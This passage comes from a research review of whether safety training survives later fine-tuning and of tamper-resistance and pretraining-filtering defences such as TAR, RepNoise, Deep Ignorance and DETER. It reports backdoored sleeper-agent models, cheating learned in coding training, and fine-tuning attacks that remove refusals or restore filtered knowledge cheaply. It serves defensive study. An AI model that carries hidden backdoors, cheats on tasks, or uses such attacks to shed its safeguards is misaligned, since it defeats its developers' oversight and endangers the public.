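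The models retained knowledge of their rules. Written reasoning that the rules did not apply preceded 92 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 per cent of the original model's. Reminding the models of the constitution did not restore their refusals.

Some of the disposition survived outside the area that the later training targeted. After learning to cheat at coding, the models with a constitution still cheated less on written tasks than the original model did. After training on harmful requests, their rate of lying barely rose, while the original model's rose more.

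Opposing training that teaches a model one kind of misconduct sometimes also makes it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether about 56,000 documents could prevent this. The documents described a world in which people had come to see AI cheating as useful for safety research, but they did not stop emergent misalignment once a model learned to cheat. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents did not prevent it either.

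### A pull towards the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so better prediction means shorter files. A model that has to compress several datasets saves the most space by fitting the largest.

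Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a small later fine-tune. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Ji and colleagues prove that as D₃ grows,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Both measures get worse, but the one for the alignment data does so about k times as fast. For Olmo 3's pretraining and fine-tuning data, k would be about 130.

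Ji and colleagues say the main weakness of their proof is that it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. A bigger problem is that it describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so the probability of an answer is an average over the datasets, weighted by their size. If an AI refuses a request in 10 per cent of 1,000 pretraining documents and in 90 per cent of 10 alignment examples, the combined model would refuse only 10.8 per cent of the time. In practice, alignment data come last and change behaviour far more than that, so the order of training matters, but the theorem leaves it out.

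Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning. They then compared training a later version on an earlier version's answers with training the earlier version on the later one's answers. Training the later version on the earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though once by only 0.0002. This suggests that models return to earlier behaviour more easily than they learn later behaviour, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the earlier answers may have been easier to predict.

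They also trained models on up to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost their safety faster at first, but the decline then slowed. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the test cannot show whether the models were pulled back towards their pretraining or simply learned from the new examples. Dataset size also doesn't explain why the documents Tice and colleagues added late in training worked nearly as well as ten times as many spread throughout it.

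### Forgetting and fragile weights

Ordinary forgetting needs no such pull. Let J_D be a loss that measures how far a model falls short of a disposition, and J_T the loss of the later fine-tune. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes J_D by at most

−η ∇J_D·∇J_T + ½Lη²‖∇J_T‖²

where L is an upper limit on the curvature of J_D. Liu and colleagues use this inequality for the loss on pretraining text, but it holds for any smooth loss. The product ∇J_D·∇J_T is positive when the fine-tune also teaches the disposition, as safety training should, and negative when the fine-tune opposes it. For unrelated data the product is near zero, which leaves only the second term. That term allows for damage that nothing in the new data corrects.

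If the learning rate is small enough, the second terms add up to at most Lη times the amount by which the fine-tune can still reduce its own loss. Midtraining on related material can shrink that amount. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on mathematics problems. Its loss on general text afterwards was 3.018 with mathematical midtraining and 3.134 without.

The customer's learning rate has a large effect on how much of the base model survives fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at different learning rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Higher rates damaged general abilities more and moved the models' internal representations further from those of the base model. Two customers could therefore fit the same data equally well but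 preserve different amounts of what the developer trained in.

Very long pretraining can make a model's weights more fragile. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. The longer-trained version was better before instruction tuning but about 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks afterwards. Springer and colleagues did not see this decline in a model with 7 billion weights at up to 3 trillion tokens. In much smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply.

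This seems to conflict with Ji and colleagues, who found that models pretrained for longer revert more readily to what they learned in pretraining. But the fast early loss of safety in their experiment would also occur if the weights were more sensitive to every update, without any pull towards older data. These studies of forgetting tested abilities and general text, so applying them to values is an inference.

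### Sleeper Agents and its replication

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that a bad disposition can persist. Anthropic trained backdoors into models, then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which provokes unsafe behaviour in order to train it away. The backdoors survived, especially in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its backdoor's trigger more precisely.

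*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, found less consistent results. Whether training removed a backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to install it, and whether the installation included written reasoning. Such reasoning seemed to make backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The researchers predict that an unrelated fine-tune, which they call pirate training, would also have removed Anthropic's original backdoors, but they did not have those models to test.

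Forgetting may explain this. A model with a backdoor already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so safety training has little to correct and barely changes the weights. Unrelated fine-tuning changes them more when the model has a lot to learn from it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the wider evidence on removing backdoors through fine-tuning as mixed. Tice and colleagues mention that a model might also feign compliance during training to protect its existing goals, but they did not test this.

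### When dispositions last

A disposition is most likely to last when later training supports it or doesn't target it, and when the developer has taught it with hundreds of millions of tokens. But most of the evidence comes from tests that closely resemble the original documents or from a few well-known scenarios such as blackmail. OpenAI used a similar quantity of documents and found no reliable benefit in realistic settings.

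Dispositions have faded after a few thousand ordinary examples when the earlier training was small. They have also been overridden when later training rewarded the opposite behaviour. A small amount of conflicting data can be enough to override a disposition if the rest is neutral, as in the Charter experiment. After training on a few conflicting examples, the Charter models of Baines and colleagues abandoned the rule more often as the disadvantages of following it grew.

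The evidence is thinnest for long reinforcement learning on coding and other practical tasks, which takes up a growing part of model training. Khursheed and colleagues cite one encouraging case, in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under this kind of reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), AI agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive such training.

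## Training a finished model to resist harmful fine-tuning

Customers who weaken a model's dispositions mostly do so by accident, but an attacker does it deliberately, with data chosen to teach what the developer wanted to exclude. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers can remove the refusals that ordinary safety training gives a chatbot. Since 2023, several groups have tried to retrain finished models so that such fine-tuning fails, takes too long or leaves the attacker with a useless model. Some of their methods protect refusals, and others try to keep knowledge of a dangerous subject out of the model.

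### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They used the two loops of meta-training, but with the opposite aim. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on a harmful task, as an attacker would. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the copy remains bad at that task while the original stays good at a useful one:

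min over θ of L_useful(θ) − λ E[ L_harmful(θ′) ]

Here θ′ stands for the weights after several steps of harmful fine-tuning, and λ sets how much the block matters relative to the useful task. The experiment used a small BERT-style model, an early type of language model that fills in missing words. The useful task was to identify people's professions, and the harmful one was to identify their gender. The method largely prevented the model from learning the harmful task without damaging its performance on the useful one.

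Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems when they tried the same kind of objective on a much larger model. The usual loss for language models has no upper limit, so training to maximise it can diverge. The outer loop also learned a shortcut, in which the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low for the rest of it.

Averaging the loss over an attack can hide how quickly the attack succeeds. Losses of 41, 2, 2 and 2 at four successive steps have the same average as a constant loss of 11.75, but in the first case the attacker has a working model after two steps.

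### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues designed Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, to avoid these problems. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights.

Training begins with an ordinary safeguard that does not itself need to resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, this safeguard is a method called Random Mapping. It gives each token in the forbidden text a fixed random vector and trains the model's internal activations to line up with these vectors instead of representing the subject. A language-modelling loss on harmless text protects the model's other knowledge.

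In each of the next 750 rounds, a simulated attack puts a copy of the model through up to 64 steps of supervised fine-tuning. The attack is one of six, each combining one of three choices of data with one of two learning rates. For biosecurity, the data are either of two collections of biology texts, or harmless text followed by biology text.

TAR then scores the attacked copy on separate forbidden text. The score is the entropy of the copy's predictions, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible next tokens:

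H = −Σ p log p

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If the model gives them all equal probability, H reaches its maximum of log(128,256), or about 11.76. No step of the attack can score higher, so the average reaches 11.76 only if every step does. The outer loop eventually kept entropy high throughout the simulated attack. A cap on the original loss should in principle work the same way, but when Tamirisa and colleagues tried one, the attacker still recovered quickly, so the reason for using entropy is partly experimental.

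To protect refusals, they replaced entropy with a preference loss. They aimed to find starting weights that would leave the model still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after a fine-tuning attack.

A separate term preserves ordinary ability, since a model full of random noise would also resist tampering. The full objective is

min over θ of λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

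L_TR is the score after the attack, negated when that score is entropy so that lower is better. L_retain is the language-modelling loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those it had before the simulated attacks began. For biosecurity, L_TR has four times the weight of L_retain.

To save computation, TAR uses MAML's first-order approximation, which ignores how changing the starting weights would change the attack's path. The gradient therefore pushes the weights towards values from which the same updates would produce a worse model, but it contains no direct information about how to slow the attack.

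TAR also reuses each attack by scoring the copy at several points, for example after every fourth step. Even so, 750 rounds of 64 steps require 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, which Tamirisa and colleagues ran on eight 80 GB graphics cards.

### Results against 26 attackers

The main tests used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, after up to 26 attacks. General ability is the score on MMLU, a broad exam, excluding the subjects closest to the forbidden one.

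| Subject | Undefended | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General ability, undefended | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR did far better than RMU after the attacks, but it lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points. A developer can reduce this loss by accepting less protection. With equal weights on the two terms, general ability in the biosecurity experiment was 62.5 per cent and accuracy after attack was 39.9 per cent.

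Meta-training produced most of the resistance. After Random Mapping alone, the attacks raised biosecurity accuracy to 61.6 per cent. Meta-training without Random Mapping held it to 35.5 per cent, but that model already scored 47.3 per cent before any attack.

The individual biosecurity results are less reassuring than the average. Eighteen of the 26 attacks ended at 30 per cent or below, but six ended above 50, and the most successful reached 68, almost the undefended score. All six used low-rank adapters or learning-rate settings that were absent from the simulated attacks. TAR did withstand some unfamiliar optimisers and batch sizes, as well as a dataset that Tamirisa and colleagues had kept out of training. In chemistry and cybersecurity, none of the 24 attacks exceeded 38 per cent.

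Harmless fine-tuning still improved the biosecurity model. After training on economics texts, its score on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent. But when TAR resisted an attack, the model also lost much of its general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this a problem for the attacker, though they note that an honest user's model would be damaged in the same way if the training data contained some forbidden material.

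TAR was much weaker at protecting refusals. After five attacks, harmful prompts succeeded on the TAR model 63.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 per cent on the original model. Before the attacks, they succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4 per cent) than on the original (14.7 per cent). TAR also lowered the model's conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Removing information from representations

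RepNoise, short for representation noising, does not simulate an attack. Domenic Rosati and others introduced it in 2024 to make a model's internal representations useless for learning harmful answers. Zloczower and colleagues summarise this family of methods with the loss

L_align(θ) − β L_harmful(θ) + α R(θ)

L_align keeps the model safe and useful, and the second term makes harmful answers less probable. R measures how far the activations on harmful examples are from random noise, and training reduces this distance at every layer. If the activations carried no information about harmful content, an attacker would have to teach the model that content from scratch.

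A model that merely refuses a harmful request may still represent the harmful answer internally, so a small change to its last layers could make it give that answer. RepNoise tries to remove the information such a change would use. But activations that look random on the training examples may still contain information that further training can recover.

### Making harmful training damage the model

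Self-destructive training lets the attacker make progress on the harmful task but tries to make that progress destroy the model's other abilities. In SEAM, a method from 2025, the central loss is the cosine similarity of two gradients. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write it as

L_SD = cos( ∇L_harmful(θ), ∇L_useful(θ) )

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A small attack step with learning rate η changes the useful loss by approximately

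−η ‖∇L_harmful‖ ‖∇L_useful‖ cos

If the cosine is negative, this change is positive, so the step that improves harmful answers makes useful ones worse. SEAM also makes harmful answers less probable and trains the model on refusals. Kuo and colleagues note that SEAM, unlike TAR, has no separate term to preserve performance on useful text and relies on the refusal training instead.

The cosine measures only the angle between the gradients, but the damage an attack does to useful performance also depends on their lengths. In a model that already performs well on useful tasks, ∇L_useful may be short, in which case the first attack steps do little damage even if the cosine is −1. The developer also sets the angle only at the weights reached during training, so the gradients may no longer conflict once an attack has moved the weights.

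Zloczower and colleagues describe two other ways to set such a trap. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that an attacker who undoes this training will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

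### A learned attacker

TAR uses a hand-written list of attackers. AntiDote, which Zloczower and colleagues survey, instead trains the model against adapters that a learned attacker generates from the model's internal activations. The attacker can therefore adapt as the defence improves, and the developer does not need to run a full fine-tune for each attack. But the defence learns only from the kinds of adapter this attacker generates, and a real fine-tune may change the model in other ways.

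### The same attacks with different random seeds

RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the released model and the original code, data and settings. They reproduced the results when they kept the training examples in a fixed order.

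When they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the results varied widely, and the reported results fell within that range. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run produced a model almost as harmful as the original Llama 2 chat model became after the same attack. An attacker could therefore break the defence by repeating the same fine-tuning a few more times.

They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, and again found that different random seeds could make the defence fail. Other small changes could also affect whether a defence appeared to work, such as different training software, slightly different fine-tuning settings or another prompt format in the final test.

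Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's results varied and traced part of the problem to a software library that had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one. The test attacks therefore presented their data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. Once the fault was corrected, the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps regardless of data order, but the outcome at 1,000 steps depended on the order.

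They also found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a significant amount of forbidden material, which had left the models with a weakness that prompts could exploit without any fine-tuning. Cleaning the data and retraining the models removed the weakness.

Tamirisa and colleagues weakened their claims between versions of the paper. In the August 2024 abstract, they stated that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps, and they reported tests of up to 5,000 steps against 28 attackers. In the final version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, and their standard attack lasts 500. Average biosecurity accuracy after attack rose from 31.3 to 35.2 per cent between the two versions.

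Qi and colleagues recommend narrow claims of this kind. They compare such claims to the rating of a residential safe, which may certify only that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which attacks a model withstands, and for how many steps. That would be useful, but it would not show that the model is safe from an attacker who uses a different attack or more steps.

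### The effect of the learning rate

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of defences at different learning rates. The set included RepNoise, which Rosati had helped develop. They fine-tuned each model on biosecurity questions from WMDP and tested it on 255 others. A run ended when accuracy passed 60 per cent, when the model's ability to predict ordinary text collapsed, or after 510 steps.

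The table shows the average number of steps to the target over three runs. The lowest learning rate was 0.000001, and the other columns are for multiples of it. ELM and GradDiff are unlearning methods that do not simulate attacks.

| Model | Accuracy at start | Lowest rate | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
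| RepNoise | 33% | not reached | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 23% | not reached | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | not reached | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model stayed below the target accuracy for all 510 steps, ending at 31 per cent. At ten times that rate, it reached the target after about 66 steps. Testing only the lowest rate would have suggested that TAR works very well.

At the middle rate, the attack took 20 steps on the unprotected model and about three times as long on TAR. TAR's lower starting score probably explains little of this delay, because ELM started even lower and the attack on it took only 23 steps. But GradDiff, a much simpler method that raises the loss on forbidden text and lowers it on other text, delayed the attack about as much as TAR did, so TAR's 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning had no clear advantage in this test.

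The unprotected model also went from 48 to over 60 per cent in 20 steps, although nothing had been removed from it. Some of the improvement presumably came from practice with the question format or from related questions, so reaching the 60 per cent target is not a pure measure of recovered knowledge in any row. This does not change how much faster the attacks became at higher rates.

Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests, and counted the training steps until 60 per cent of the answers were harmful. RepNoise did better than TAR on this test. At the middle learning rate it lasted 130 steps, compared with 76 for TAR and 63 for an unprotected model. At the highest rate the figures were 63, 46 and 40 respectively. The comparison is rough, because the defended models may derive from different versions of Llama.

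### Why simulated attacks do not cover real ones

The learning rate alone cannot explain TAR's failure in the sweep. TAR had trained against simulated attacks at 20 and 40 times the sweep's lowest rate, so a rate 30 times the lowest falls within that range. The batch size was different, however, and so were the data, since none of the simulated attacks used WMDP questions.

In the original tests, the six successful attacks included some at an unusually low rate, so high rates alone do not explain TAR's failures. More likely, TAR learned to resist a particular set of fine-tunes and generalised poorly to others, much as networks that Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on odd moduli failed on even ones.

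TAR's development supports this explanation. An early version was vulnerable to attacks that combined harmless and harmful data. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the ones they simulated, biosecurity accuracy after these attacks fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent. The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9 to 35.2 per cent, so the benefit extended beyond the attack they added.

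Among inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated attack steps, the longer ones kept the attacker's loss high for longer. Protection lasted well beyond 64 steps in many tests, so TAR generalised to some extent to attacks longer than those it simulated. A developer can increase protection by using more computation, but the attacker can respond by training for longer.

Zloczower and colleagues find that all fifteen defences they surveyed make narrow assumptions about the attack, such as that it will change the weights only slightly, that it will resemble a short simulated fine-tune, or that it will preserve a link between harmful and useful behaviour that nothing maintains after release. They tested six of the defences, including CTRAP and SDD but not TAR, RepNoise, SEAM or AntiDote. They applied each defence to four models and attacked at three learning rates. Each attack was simply further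 training on the same 9,000 harmful examples, for three passes through the data.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's. However, a defence called VAA kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and some successful attacks also reduced the model's general ability, so they would not fully satisfy an attacker who wants a capable assistant.

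Tamirisa and colleagues think future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses by simulating more attacks. Their example shows that this can work against a known attack. It is a much less convincing defence against someone who chooses the attack after release, because the developer would have to anticipate every kind of fine-tune that works. They also acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance and that it should only supplement other protections.

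A delay may still keep users from removing a safeguard by accident, but a determined attacker needs very little compute to run a few dozen extra steps on a model of this size.

These methods also start with a model that learned the dangerous material in pretraining, and resistance to fine-tuning does not guarantee that the material is gone. Kuo and colleagues did no fine-tuning and still got harmful answers from models protected with TAR and SEAM, though less often from the TAR models.

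## Making knowledge harder to relearn during pretraining

Safety training after pretraining mostly hides dangerous knowledge but leaves it in the weights, so a short fine-tune can bring it back. A developer can instead keep the subject out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable data and enough training.

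An attacker can supply facts that were kept out of pretraining, as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. A model that already knows general biology and can read scientific English may also learn them quickly. Keeping a subject out of pretraining therefore protects best when the facts are hard to obtain and mostly unrelated to what the model already knows.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge behind the biosecurity questions in WMDP, the benchmark that the developers of TAR also used. Their filter has two stages:

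1. A blocklist of technical terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the forbidden subject. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need a further check.
2. A small classifier, which reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores as dangerous.

Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8.4 per cent of those in pretraining and 9.4 per cent of those in midtraining.

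Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on these WMDP questions, well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and their unrelated abilities did not decline.

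Anthropic has reported a smaller effect from a similar approach. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut a model's margin over random guessing by a third on a test of harmful capabilities.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences in the comparison. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

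Filtering did little to stop models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract before each question. The filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the models also had the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little.

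Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing dispositions such as toxicity. Other groups filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be toxic or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can catch.

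They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers than running 10,000 steps, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect.

### A faster attack on the same model

Rosati and colleagues included the strictly filtered model in the learning-rate sweep described in the previous section. It started at 41 per cent accuracy on WMDP, and the target was again 60 per cent. At ten times the sweep's lowest learning rate, it reached only 48 per cent after 510 steps. At thirty times that rate, it reached the target after about 126 steps. Rosati and colleagues did not report results for lower rates, because the unfiltered version of this model learns too little at those rates for a useful comparison.

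At the highest rate, the filtered model lasted almost twice as long as TAR and more than ten times as long as an unprotected Llama model. But these models come from two different families, and the published sweep has no row for the unfiltered version of Deep Ignorance, so it does not show how much of the delay came from filtering.

The gap between 126 steps and 10,000 is probably due more to the training data than to the learning rate. The sweep used benchmark questions as training data, which teach biology but also shortcuts, such as choosing the longest answer. Training on scientific papers teaches the biology without the shortcuts, and O'Brien and colleagues had also removed many of the questions that can be answered using such shortcuts.

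### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology.

They first labelled a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features people can interpret. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole pretraining set. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security.

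The experiments treated the medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves them in the context but gives the model no training signal for predicting them. Removal masks the loss and also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

For the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed the model's performance on biology less than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

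The factor of 7,000 measures the model's lack of knowledge at release, and relearning was far easier than that figure might suggest. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. Compared with the unlearning method RMU, relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after removal.

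Token removal also made a later behaviour easier to train. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused both kinds at similar rates. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. Because of that trouble, a developer could not easily teach them to refuse some medical topics and answer others.

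### DETER

Filtering never tells the model what to do with forbidden text, and the model can still pick up related knowledge from what remains. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add training against the removed documents. They also use medicine as the stand-in, and the method has three parts:

1. A classifier ranks the pretraining documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until they make up 20 per cent of the tokens.
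2. The model trains on the rest in the usual way.
3. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one suppression step on documents from the most medical 5 per cent, which makes its predictions of them worse.

In its simplest form, a suppression step is gradient descent with the sign reversed:

θ ← θ + cη∇L_removed(θ)

Here c multiplies the usual learning rate η and so sets how strongly the knowledge is suppressed. Glarou and Jaggi used c = 5, or 3 for their largest model. They also tried six more elaborate objectives, such as making the model's predictions on medical text as uniform as possible, but plain gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance to relearning and general ability.

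The optimisers compute each step from running averages of recent slopes, called the optimiser state, rather than from the raw slope. DETER keeps one state for ordinary training and another for suppression, so the two kinds of step affect each other only through the weights. In a test on a model with 224 million weights, the loss on biology text rose by 54.1 with a shared state and by 2.0 with separate states. Sharing the state also seemed to suppress medical knowledge more at first, but almost all of the extra suppression disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

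The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The RMU column is for RMU applied after document filtering.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
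| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

DETER did best at every model size, and its lead over document filtering grew as the models got larger. Token filtering had a much smaller advantage here than in Rathi and Radford's largest model, which was larger and was trained with a different filtering threshold.

In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is very little text, equal to about 300 medical papers of 7,000 tokens each, compared with 15 after document filtering. Training a model of this size on it should take less than a minute on one modern data-centre graphics card. It is also only 0.010 per cent of the model's pretraining tokens. The share was about 0.017 per cent for the smallest model, so relearning did not become harder in proportion to the amount of pretraining.

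DETER's lead over token filtering also depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models until they had used 0.08 per cent as many tokens as in pretraining. By then, the models trained with DETER and with token filtering did about equally well on medical questions. Both still scored lower than models trained with document filtering, and low scores are the aim.

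The next table shows the cost of the method as the increase in loss compared with the unfiltered model:

| Weights | General text, filtering | General text, DETER | Biology questions, filtering | Biology questions, DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.49 | +1.01 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1,030 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.59 |

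The loss on general text barely changed. The loss on biology rose more, but at the largest size filtering caused most of that increase. DETER raised the largest model's loss by 4.09 on medical questions and by 0.16 on general-knowledge questions, so suppression was fairly selective. Filtering alone raised the loss on general-knowledge questions by 0.03.

Starting suppression later made relearning even slower. When it began 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, the model with 521 million weights needed 16 times as many tokens to relearn as it did after document filtering. However, the loss on biology questions rose by 1.02 instead of 0.70. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training the model has not yet separated medicine from related subjects, and that larger models may separate them sooner.

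They pretrained each model with only one random seed, and all their attacks used medical papers. It is unknown whether the advantage would keep growing in models a hundred times larger or hold for a truly dangerous subject.

### Viral proteins

Developers of biological models already use filtering as a safeguard and often publish the models' weights. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several other institutions tested filtering on protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein, as BERT does with words.

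Maiwald and colleagues compared filters ranging from one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. The two broadest filters made the models clearly worse at predicting viral proteins, while the loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008.

The effect grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between rankings and laboratory measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the two improved equally. But most of the largest filtered model's loss in performance was on retroviruses, and it lost almost none on some other virus families, so filtering can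 look effective on average while giving almost no protection for some families.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 graphics card and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, and the fine-tuned models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

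Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. That condition matters more than the compute cost. The proteins came from a standard public database, so data is hardly the bottleneck here that O'Brien and colleagues hope for. It may be one for knowledge that nobody has written down in one place.

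### Why missing information is not a guarantee

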